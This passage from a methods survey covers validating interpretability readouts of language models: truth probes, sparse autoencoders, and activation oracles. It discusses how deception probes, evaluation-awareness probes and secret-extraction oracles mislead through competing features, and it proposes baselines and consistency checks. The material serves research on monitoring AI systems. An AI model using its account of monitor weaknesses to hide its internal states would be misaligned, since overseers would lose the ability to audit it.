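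CI distinguishes a truth probe from the animal probe in the discussion of CCS. With the ending "Yes", a truth probe gives 1 to "Cats are mammals" and 0 to "Cats are not mammals". With "No", it gives 0 and 1, so its CI is 0. The animal probe gives 1 to both "Yes" texts and 0 to both "No" texts, so its CI is 1. PC is 0 for both probes. For the animal probe, this is because two of the probabilities in the formula are equal, so the sign of their difference is 0. PC is therefore not useful alone, and the paper recommends reading CI and PC together with accuracy.

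The researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt" to check that the measures respond to negation. On models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed CI by an average of 0.322, compared with a difference of 0.073 between negated and rephrased pairs. They compared only cases with at least 62.5 percent accuracy, and selecting those cases requires labels.

The study did not add a competing feature. Some competing features would pass the check because they reverse under negation just as truth does. Alice's beliefs are one example, since if she thinks that cats are mammals, she also rejects "Cats are not mammals". In the study's own data, a probe for offensive language could separate "Women are too emotional to lead" from "Women are effective leaders in many fields" without representing what the model believes about either.

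### Ensembles and easy labelled examples

Canavan and colleagues tested two further repairs. An ensemble combines many probes in the hope that some track the right property even if the most prominent one does not. Their ensembles used up to 256 random directions or principal components, weighted either by agreement with the rest of the ensemble or by performance on the easy task of comparing numbers. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided political leaning on LIAR but still followed toxicity on Civil Comments. Rescaling the probes so that those with the most variable scores no longer dominated made results worse in the test with the professor.

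The other repair trains one probe on both the CCS loss for the difficult questions and an ordinary labelled loss for the number comparisons. The labels can exclude properties unrelated to which number is larger, but they cannot separate truth from what most people would say, because people seldom get such comparisons wrong. Like the ensembles, this combination sometimes did better than the older methods, but neither repair was reliable across all the tests. A validator should therefore repeat the test after any repair instead of assuming that the readout no longer follows the competing feature.

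### Which competitors to try first

It makes sense to start with features that a simple script can change, then move on to those that require careful writing or specially chosen questions.

| Competing feature | How to separate it from the target |
|---|---|
| Position | Present the options in a random order |
| Length | Add neutral sentences to a random half of the texts |
| Format | Rewrite the same requests as multiple-choice questions and as ordinary messages |
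| Topic | Include as many positive as negative cases on each topic |
| Sentiment | Use pleasant and unpleasant statements that are equally often true |
| A character's view | Add an opinion at random, in varied wording and at several strengths |
| What most people would say | Choose questions on which the common answer is wrong as often as it is right |

For the last row, the experimenter has to vary the feature by choosing questions, because nobody can randomly assign what people believe about a fact. Topic and sentiment are worth including because probes have followed them even when nobody deliberately added them as distractions. With T5-11B, CCS mostly learned from the DBpedia texts whether a text was about a company, and on COPA, the leading direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones.

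Format matters most for readouts of evaluation awareness, because tests often have a recognizable format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used labels to train two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained to separate questions in well-known benchmarks from real users' messages of similar length. Devbunova then had another model rewrite the users' messages in benchmark format, added opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as informal test prompts, and trained a second probe on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

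| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Tests in ordinary format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages in ordinary format | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe clearly followed the format. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic style without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the tone was not responsible. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) takes the second probe as evidence of a genuine signal for context, but the data don't establish this. The second probe saw examples from all four sources in training, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. It also classified all the prompts containing a line of everyday dialogue as tests, even though such a line gives a model little reason to suspect one.

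Deception readouts need their own competing features. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested existing deception probes on honest texts that resemble deception and found that they often reacted to harmless sarcasm and recitation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds other competitors, namely the persona a model adopts, whether it complies with an instruction, and how likely its words are. The probe it proposes is trained on simple facts, including cases where the user asks for the opposite of the true answer, so that obeying the user and telling the truth no longer coincide.

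### Competitors that nobody listed

A readout that passes these tests did not follow the competing features tested, at the strengths and in the texts used. It may still follow some property other than truth. A failure is easier to interpret because it shows that the readout, or the method that produced it, can follow the wrong feature.

These experiments show how easily a competing feature can go unnoticed in the data. In the script dataset, 58 percent of the safe scripts contained at least one command written by a weaker model, and none of the malicious scripts did. A probe could therefore recognise some safe scripts by the weaker model's style, without detecting malice. In Devbunova's experiment, some rewritten prompts initially contained an answer that the rewriting model had added by mistake. With those answers included, the standard probe classified 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice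 rewrites as tests. Removing the answers raised the figure to 94 or 95 percent, so they had been hiding much of the effect of the multiple-choice format.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, where there are no labels to check against. A validator can look for competing features that are not yet on the list by reading the highest- and lowest-scoring texts and adding whatever they have in common to the next round of tests. This helps only if a person can recognise the shared feature.

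The beliefs of a simulated expert are even harder to rule out, because they would match the model's own beliefs on most questions. To tell the two apart, a validator would need questions on which the model and the expert disagree. Choosing those questions requires knowing what the model believes, which is what the readout was supposed to reveal.

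## Comparing with baselines that cannot see the model's state

Adding a competing feature changes the data. A baseline leaves the data alone and replaces the readout with something that has no way of knowing the model's state. Suppose a readout agrees with an answer key on 80 percent of questions. Write $D$ for that result and $S$ for the claim that the readout follows the state. The result multiplies the odds of $S$ by

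$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid \text{not } S)}$$

A baseline helps estimate the denominator of this fraction. If a procedure without access to the state also reaches 80 percent, the fraction is close to 1, and the score is no evidence about the state.

Five baselines are in use, and each removes something different.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | The target model's activations | Any fitting |
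| Untrained copy of the target model | The text and the model's architecture | Everything the model learned |
| Input text alone | The text and the predictor's own knowledge | The activations |
| Text recovered from the activation | The words that can be rebuilt | Everything else in the activation |
| Activation from the wrong input or model | The readout and its question | The state in question |

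### Random directions

CCS starts from a random probe and improves it, so the obvious baseline is the probe before training. Burns and colleagues did not report its accuracy. In a 2023 replication with UnifiedQA and GPT-J, untrained linear probes averaged 75 percent accuracy on some of the easier datasets. On a large test set, choosing the better of each probe's two signs explains only a small part of the accuracy above chance.

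This is probably because a random direction mostly picks up whatever varies most. If the activations have variance $\lambda_i$ along their $i$-th principal component, the variance along a random direction in $d$ dimensions averages $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \lambda_i$, so each component contributes in proportion to its variance. Where truth is the main difference between the paired texts, even a random probe will partly follow it. Training can still add a lot, since raising accuracy from 75 to 95 percent would remove four fifths of the errors. But that is a gain of 20 points, whereas a comparison with guessing at 50 percent would suggest a gain of 45.

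The replication also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by running it repeatedly and forcing each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, with one probe for all the datasets, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92 to 91 percent. Combinations of these probes often work too, and just choosing which of the 20 to include gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, candidate truth directions.

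However, the 20 probes probably relied on overlapping information. Removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels to about 50 percent. This is compatible with finding 20 accurate probes in perpendicular directions. If $m$ is the removed direction and $v_1, \dots, v_{20}$ are the probe directions, all of length 1, then $\sum_i (v_i \cdot m)^2 \le 1$, so every $v_i$ can have a cosine similarity of up to $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ with $m$. Each probe can then read a weak copy of the same difference, which is enough for good accuracy if little else varies along $v_i$. Twenty accurate probes therefore don't count as 20 independent confirmations, and removing one probe's direction may not remove the information.

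A constant output is an even simpler baseline, with a CCS loss of 0.20 at best. Trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on held-out pairs, because they gave both halves of a pair a probability near 1 or both a probability near 0, yet their averaged answers were still accurate. So a high held-out loss shows that a probe is inconsistent on new questions, but doesn't prove that it has learned nothing.

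For the random baseline, a validator can draw a hundred or more random directions, apply the same normalisation and choice of sign as for the readout, and report where the readout's score ranks among theirs.

### Control tasks for the probe's capacity

A random direction shows how much accuracy is available without fitting. With fitting, a powerful probe could learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with probes that labelled each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

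The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. For example, "cat" might always be labelled a verb and "ran" an article. The labels follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
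| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as good at memorising random labels, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

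Two later papers dispute what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy for that task is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.5 percent on random labels. Its selectivity of 19.8 would make it the least selective probe compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to an assumption that the activations contain nothing relevant to a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels with the help of the activations. The count is higher for a probe that has to memorise, even when its accuracy is high.

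A control can be designed to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another, so position alone can't explain their scores.

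The control for a label-free probe can use mismatched contrast pairs, as described earlier. It can also break the link between the input and what the target model knows, as in the PersonaQA experiments below.

### Untrained copies of the target model

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any structure that a readout finds there must come from the text or the architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

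They scored the results with a common automatic procedure. A language model reads texts in which one SAE direction is active and writes a description of that direction. It then uses the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text mark where the direction was active. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Although the random networks had learned nothing, someone reading the descriptions could easily have concluded that the SAE had found concepts the networks had learned.

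A further control suggests that the apparent concepts in the random networks came from the starting vectors, which stay the same each time a word occurs. Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that "dog" no longer had a consistent representation, and the scores fell to near chance. An SAE direction that responds only to "dog" is easy to describe and would score well, whether or not the network computes anything about dogs.

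In trained models, the directions responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas in random models they mostly continued to respond to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring abstractness alongside the usual scores. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and they don't claim that SAEs on trained models find only single words.

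Follow-up work has widened the problem. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the target model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One version fixed the dictionary directions at random values, another did the same to the weights that determine when each direction is active, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

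| Measure | SAEs with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most, because researchers often treat successful edits as stronger evidence than descriptions. These baselines still had some access to the model's state, because the parts that were not fixed learned from a trained model's activations. In the third version, a direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which leaves room for a learned component of length up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. The results show that good scores don't require a fully learned dictionary, but they don't show that the learned part is useless. A separate test on synthetic data with known features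 is better suited to that question.

The same baseline is easy to run for other readouts, because it only requires repeating the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. A sentiment probe should keep some of its accuracy on that copy, since words such as "terrible" remain recognisable, but a probe for facts about cities should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the answers can be predicted from the wording of the sentences.

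### The input text alone

For verbalizers, the most important baseline is a language model that answers the same question from the original text, without any activations. Li and colleagues ran this comparison for two methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of all the tokens at one layer. Patchscopes needs no training and inserts a single activation into an ordinary model's prompt. The questions were about facts related to something in the text, such as the currency of a country. Llama 3 was the target model, the verbalizer and the text-only baseline. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

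| Question (number of examples) | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country (128) | 79 | 31 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from (36) | 45 | 21 | 58 |
| Position an athlete plays (1,344) | 66 | 41 | 59 |
| Sport an athlete plays (1,088) | 84 | 73 | 76 |
| Company behind a product (864) | 67 | 32 | 67 |
| Constellation of a star (176) | 41 | 28 | 43 |
| Average of the six | 64 | 38 | 64 |

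LIT and the text-only baseline tied at 64 percent. On a second model, Ministral, the text-only baseline scored 68 percent and LIT scored 61. These tasks therefore can't show that a verbalizer reports anything about the target model beyond its input.

The tie on Llama 3 depends on an average that gives 36 questions about food the same weight as 1,344 about athletes. Weighted by the number of questions, LIT scores about 71 percent and the text-only baseline about 66. But an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and Li and colleagues note that this penalises the baseline, which tends to write long replies. LIT learned during training to answer briefly, so its advantage on athletes may come from the activations or from shorter answers.

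A text-only baseline can be much simpler than a language model and still predict labels computed from the model's internals better than the model does. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models predicted how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome. The true labels came from the models' activations and had three levels. They trained a linear classifier on only the initial vectors of two words from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". It was correct 50 percent of the time for Llama-3-70B and 57 percent for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 46 and 48 percent for the models themselves.

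### Text recovered from the activation

A verbalizer doesn't receive the original text, so one could object that the text-only baseline has an unfair advantage. To address this, Li and colleagues trained an inversion model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild the original text from the activations. An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the rebuilt text alone.

With the activations of all tokens at layer 15, the inversion was nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. Using the reconstructed text, Llama 3 answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, averaged over the six categories. This matches both its score with the original text and LIT's score. A verbalizer could therefore reach its score by implicitly rebuilding the prompt and answering from general knowledge.

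Single activations were much harder to invert. The better of two inversion models reached a BLEU score of only 13, and its sentences often had the right structure but the wrong key words. Answers based on these sentences were correct about 31 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for Patchscopes. Patchscopes had an advantage because it produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer, and a question counted as correct if any output contained the answer. When Patchscopes was limited to a single layer of each model, its accuracy was about 10 percent.

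These experiments show that text inversion is a possible explanation, but not that LIT or Patchscopes work that way, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. To find out, a validator needs questions that can't be answered from the text.

### Facts that only the target model knows

Li and colleagues created such questions by inventing people. Their PersonaQA dataset has 72 personas, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They fine-tuned target models on hundreds of biographies and interviews for each persona, then recorded activations for the sentence "My name is" followed by the name. The verbalizer had never seen the biographies. There were three versions:

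- In the original, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In PersonaQA-Shuffled, the same names have facts that belonged to other personas, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In PersonaQA-Fantasy, everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six attributes, with Llama 3 as target and verbalizer.

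| Version | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.2 | 32.7 | 22.7 |
| Shuffled | 1.2 | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original version, LIT scored twice as high as the baseline, which suggests that it had access to privileged information. On Ministral, the gap for countries was even larger, with 100 percent for LIT and 3 percent for the text-only baseline. But shuffling the facts reduced LIT's score to 1 percent. The verbalizer had been guessing the country from the name and stating it more briefly than the baseline did. So beating a text-only baseline isn't enough to show that a readout uses the model's internal state if the baseline may have scored lower for another reason, such as giving longer answers.

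Patchscopes seems to retain some ability on the shuffled data, but most of this comes from two attributes, sport and board game, which have few plausible answers. Li and colleagues asked an ordinary model the same questions, giving it as many attempts as Patchscopes had outputs and again counting a question as correct if any attempt was right. The ordinary model scored 19 percent on both attributes, compared with 24 and 27 percent for Patchscopes. Most of Patchscopes' score on these attributes can therefore be explained by many attempts at a small set of answers.

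The shuffled version also lets us test directly whose knowledge LIT's answers reflect. Li and colleagues used a target model that had learned the shuffled facts and compared LIT's answers with both the original and the shuffled facts. The countries LIT gave matched the original facts 94 percent of the time and the facts the target had learned only 3 percent of the time. For Mohammad Aziz, LIT would typically answer Pakistan, although the target model had learned France.

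The verbalizer's failure on the fantasy version is harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts well enough to complete sentences about them with 50 to 92 percent accuracy, depending on the attribute. But it might not retrieve someone's favourite drink when it reads only "My name is", leaving nothing for the verbalizer to find. In a larger fantasy dataset, with 200 personas and at most ten possible values per attribute, a probe trained with labels on the target's activations averaged only about 25 percent on new personas. That isn't far above guessing, so the verbalizer may have failed partly because the activations held little of the information.

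### Activations from the wrong model or the wrong input

This ambiguity disappears when the target is known to lack the information. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the verbalizer on the fantasy personas and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on them. A faithful reading would score zero, because the target has no information about where Gravos Brixuna lives. LIT still gave the "correct" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 percent. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses among ten values, but the others must come from what the verbalizer learned in fine-tuning, since the activation supplied at most the persona's name.

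An auditor who saw only the output would have reported that Llama 3 knows these people. An auditor could make the same error with a claim such as "the model suspects a test" if the verbalizer itself recognises the test.

Swapping the input is easier than finding a model that lacks the knowledge. A validator records an activation from an unrelated text of the same format, asks the verbalizer the same question, and counts how often the same claim appears. If "the model suspects a test" appears in 30 percent of explanations for real test prompts and 28 percent for ordinary messages, the verbalizer is mostly making the claim regardless of the input.

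The answer can also come from the wording of the question. When Li and colleagues gave LIT an activation from a text about a New Zealand coin and added to the question that the currency "must be" the shekel, LIT answered that it was. An oracle prompt such as "Is the model hiding something?" therefore needs the same wrong-input control as any other prompt, with the wording unchanged.

### The reply from builders of activation oracles

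To address the problem of text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on secrets that the target model had learned in training. When the secret was a word that the target only hints at, the oracle named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method based on internals. A predictor given only the prompt could not identify the word.

Another task is less convincing evidence against text inversion. The target receives a hidden instruction in base64, a standard text encoding that anyone can reverse. The oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier internal method, but a reader of the full prompt could decode the instruction too. Also, information missing from the prompt may still be obtainable by prompting the target. One simple attack made the target continue a sentence beginning "The secret is". The oracles matched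 or exceeded the best such attacks on two of the three secret-keeping tasks, but on the third, prompting the target worked better.

Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of PersonaQA with shuffled facts. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5 percent for an untrained verbalizer to about 14 percent for the full oracle, and it was 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5. Since the facts no longer fit the names, this is evidence that oracles can extract some knowledge that exists only in the target's weights, although their answers are still wrong most of the time.

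They argue that the target model may be as responsible for the low scores as the oracle. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 percent of open questions correctly, but only about 55 percent of yes-no questions about the same facts, close to chance. Knowledge this fragile may not be present in the activations for a name alone. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to believe a particular answer.

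*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) presents AObench, a test suite designed to account for the text-inversion problem. One test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens preceded by different contexts and checks whether its answers differ appropriately. An oracle that only recognised the tokens would give the same answer each time. But an oracle could still pass by recovering the earlier context, which attention has copied into those activations. The test therefore rules out an oracle that reads only the tokens it was given activations for, but not text inversion in general.

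They took a similar approach to training data. A language model splits the target's written reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second. The question is hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the target's activations on that text. Replacing the original questions with these raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. All their changes together raised it to 0.435.

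On one AObench task, the oracle has to explain why the target model is about to reconsider its reasoning. Given only the last activation, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5. With about 20 activations it matched a text-only baseline, and with 50 it beat the baseline, scoring 2.10. But the oracle had been trained to answer this kind of question, while the baseline was an ordinary model prompted with the question. A fairer comparison would train the text-only model in the same way. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project and found that the trained text-only model performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider the result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. This comparison matters most for monitoring, so it should be repeated carefully.

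### Do models explain themselves better than others do?

If a verbalizer only read the input text from an activation, a more capable model should do the job better. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each description by how well another model's predictions from it correlated with the direction's actual activity, with 100 for a perfect correlation.

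| Explainer of full activations from Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 49.3 |
| Looking up the most similar known direction | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a translation layer fitted in advance | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a random translation layer | 12.6 |

The close relative did almost as well as the model itself, and the much larger model improved greatly once its inputs were translated into its own coordinates. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, with no sign of a special faculty of self-knowledge. Qwen3-8B did worse than a simple lookup, so a general ability to write plausible descriptions was not enough.

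The same pattern appeared when models predicted the effects of changing an input. Qwen3-8B predicted exactly how removing a hint would affect its own answer in 83.4 percent of cases, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Here the explainer sees the text and starts as a copy of the target, so it may work out what it would answer. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier experiment of the same kind. They accept that a model has privileged access if it simulates its own computation, but deny that this shows it monitoring its internal states.

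A verbalizer built from the target model probably reads the target's activations better than one built from an unrelated model, but it also shares more of the target's knowledge. If both models have learned a fact, a validator can't tell whether a correct answer came from the target's activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

### How to interpret a tie with the text

If a verbalizer ties with a text-only baseline, the test can't distinguish reading the state from reading the input, but the verbalizer may still be using the activation. LIT was not given the text, so to name a country's currency it must at least have recovered the country from the activation.

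A tie also does not show that the activation contains nothing beyond the text. Bauer and colleagues point out that a text-only baseline built from the target model can compute the same activations itself. If the target represents a prompt as a likely test, a copy of the target that reads the prompt will probably form the same representation and may report it. The verbalizer and the copy then tie because both have access to the state. A text-only predictor from an unrelated model family gives a better estimate of what could be inferred without that access.

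A readout and a text-only predictor can also have the same accuracy but be right on different questions. If each is right on 64 of 100 questions, they may have only 50 of those in common, with each getting 14 that the other gets wrong. The activations may then be adding information that the text-only predictor lacks. A validator should therefore compare answers question by question and check whether adding the readout's output to the text-only predictor improves its accuracy on new cases.

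The scoring rule can also create a false tie. On a flattery-detection task, the original activation oracle was correct 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing, because it nearly always answered "No". When Bauer and colleagues instead scored it by the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", its AUC was 0.83.

How much a tie matters depends on what the oracle is for. If reading the transcript works equally well, the oracle adds nothing as a monitor that decides which conversations need attention. Bauer and colleagues note that the oracle could still show whether a specific activation contains a piece of information, or help audit a model that differs from the baseline. If the oracle is meant to support a claim about what this particular model believes, a tie means that the test provides no support for it.

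Li and colleagues suggest avoiding many of these problems by collecting inputs on which the target and the verbalizer give different answers. The validator queries the verbalizer first without the target's activations and then with them. If the verbalizer's answers change to match the target's, including where the target is wrong, the activations must be responsible. For a truth readout, this means testing on inputs that the target gets wrong.

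## Using agreement and logical consistency in place of labels

Without labels, a researcher can check whether a readout gives the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes, and whether its answers agree with those of other readouts and are logically consistent. Disagreement between readouts puts a lower limit on their error. Suppose two yes-no readouts are meant to report the same state but differ on 30 percent of cases. Exactly one is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates add up to at least 30 percent, and the worse readout is wrong at least 15 percent of the time. Readouts that always agree can still have any error rate, because they can make the same mistakes.

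| What varies | What disagreement shows | What agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The fitting procedure does not settle on one readout | Every run may have found the same wrong property |
| Wording | The answer depends partly on how someone phrased the question | The readout may follow something that all the wordings share |
| Layer | The readout recovers different things at different depths | Neighbouring layers contain much the same information |
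| Dataset | The readout relies on something peculiar to one dataset | A competing feature may occur in every dataset |
| Logical form | The scores are not coherent probabilities of truth | Any coherent set of opinions would pass |
| Repeated samples | The verbalizer has no settled answer | The settled answer may be wrong |
| Method | At least one method is wrong wherever they differ | The methods may share their errors |

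### Random seeds

Schouten and Bloem ran CCS 30 times on each of four datasets, using activations from the answer and from the full stop after it. The table gives the average accuracy (%) and standard deviation of these runs.

| Dataset | Answer | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |

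An average can obscure the difference between runs that succeed and runs that fail. At the full stop, the EntailmentBank probes ranged from 48 to 94 percent with a median of 93, so most runs did very well and a few learned nothing useful.

Measuring these accuracies required an answer key, but a validator can see the same problem without one by comparing the runs' answers. A probe with 48 percent accuracy and one with 94 percent can agree on at most 54 percent of questions. Because the sign of a CCS probe is arbitrary, the validator should also try reversing one of them, but here that raises the maximum agreement only to 58 percent.

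The COPA result at the full stop shows that stability is not enough, since the accuracy hardly varied but was no better than guessing. The validator should compare answers as well as accuracies, because two probes that guessed at random would both score about 50 percent but agree on only about half of the questions.

Schouten and Bloem found that CCS was least reliable on the datasets where no single eigenvalue stood out. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a reason to look for a second property that differs within the contrast pairs. Switching to a method with no random starting point, such as their eigenvalue method, removes the disagreement but leaves the second property in the data.

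### Rewording the question

Verbalizers, unlike probes, need a question, and its phrasing can change their output. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there to be washed, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. For 16 of these, Jo gave an activation oracle the activations from the point where the model states its recommendation. This should be an easy test, since the answer is in the text.

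| Question to the oracle | Correct out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

The activations were the same each time, so the failure on the first question doesn't mean that they lacked the answer. Jo concludes that a negative result from an oracle can't be interpreted unless the same wording has succeeded on a case where the answer is known.

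The third question has a different weakness because the oracle will usually pick one of the two options even if the activations contain neither. On activations from unrelated texts, 19 of its 23 clear answers were "drive". The 11 answers of "walk" therefore reflect more than a bias toward one option, but an answer of "drive" would have been little evidence of what the activations contained. A validator needs to run two controls for every wording, one with activations that contain the answer and one with activations that don't.

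Rewording a yes-no question may change only the oracle's cut-off for answering "No". Bauer and colleagues found that the AUC of activation oracles is much less sensitive to phrasing than their accuracy. If two wordings produce different answers but their scores rank the cases in the same order, the disagreement comes from the cut-off, and the validator can correct for it by comparing scores instead of answers.

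### Layers and datasets

Disagreement between layers is harder to interpret, because a model may not have computed the state yet at an early layer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. For Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 6 percent of the time with activations from halfway through the model and 41 percent of the time with those from three quarters of the way through. For Gemma-2-9B, the best of the three depths they considered was a quarter of the way through. They chose these depths by accuracy, which can't be measured when the state is unknown.

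Agreement between neighbouring layers is weak evidence, like the recurrence of NLA claims across neighbouring tokens. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, and most of the content carries over.

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, an older paper, reports the largest comparison across datasets. It covers about 1,500 linear probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, combining eight fitting methods (some with labels and some without), 18 datasets and ten layers. Each probe's score was its accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36 percent of probes scored above 80 percent.

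This measure inflates scores on difficult datasets. Guessing achieves $50/60 = 83$ percent of the best probe's accuracy when that probe is right 60 percent of the time, but only 51 percent when it is right 99 percent of the time. Raw accuracies would therefore be more informative. And as with the Amazon reviews, a probe that transfers well may be detecting a competing feature that the datasets share.

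### Negation and conjunction

Logical checks are more demanding than rewording because the answer has to change in a specific way. In Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), a probe trained with labels scored above 80 percent on the original sentences but between 40 and 60 percent on negated ones. If it had ignored the word "not", it would have been wrong about the negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, and its score would have fallen to about 20 percent. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the same paper found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth.

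An experiment by Schouten and Bloem suggests how a score near 50 percent could arise. They used four versions of each sentence about a city, naming the right or wrong country, with or without "not". They found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2-7B. One separated true sentences from false ones, another tracked whether the sentence would be true without the "not", and the third tracked whether "not" was present.

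Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true sentence and $-1$ for a false one, and let $\beta$ be the same for the sentence with any "not" removed. A probe that mixes the first two directions has the score $w_1\tau + w_2\beta$. In ordinary sentences $\beta = \tau$, and in negated sentences $\beta = -\tau$, so the score is

$$(w_1 + w_2)\,\tau \quad\text{without "not"}, \qquad (w_1 - w_2)\,\tau \quad\text{with "not"}$$

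If the two weights are equal, the probe works well on ordinary sentences but has no signal on negated ones. Testing it only on ordinary sentences could not reveal this, because $\tau$ and $\beta$ are identical on them.

CCS trains its probe to score the endings "Yes" and "No" as opposites, so consistency between them is partly a result of the training. A validator should therefore test a kind of negation that the probe was not trained on, such as "not" inside the sentence.

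Negation also helps to separate truth from likelihood. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a researcher who had worked on the negated datasets reported a correlation of −0.89 between truth and likelihood for negated statements about Spanish–English translations, so a probe that tracked likelihood would get most of them wrong. Truth probes often transferred to the negated datasets, which is evidence against their tracking likelihood.

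For conjunctions, the laws of probability set exact limits:

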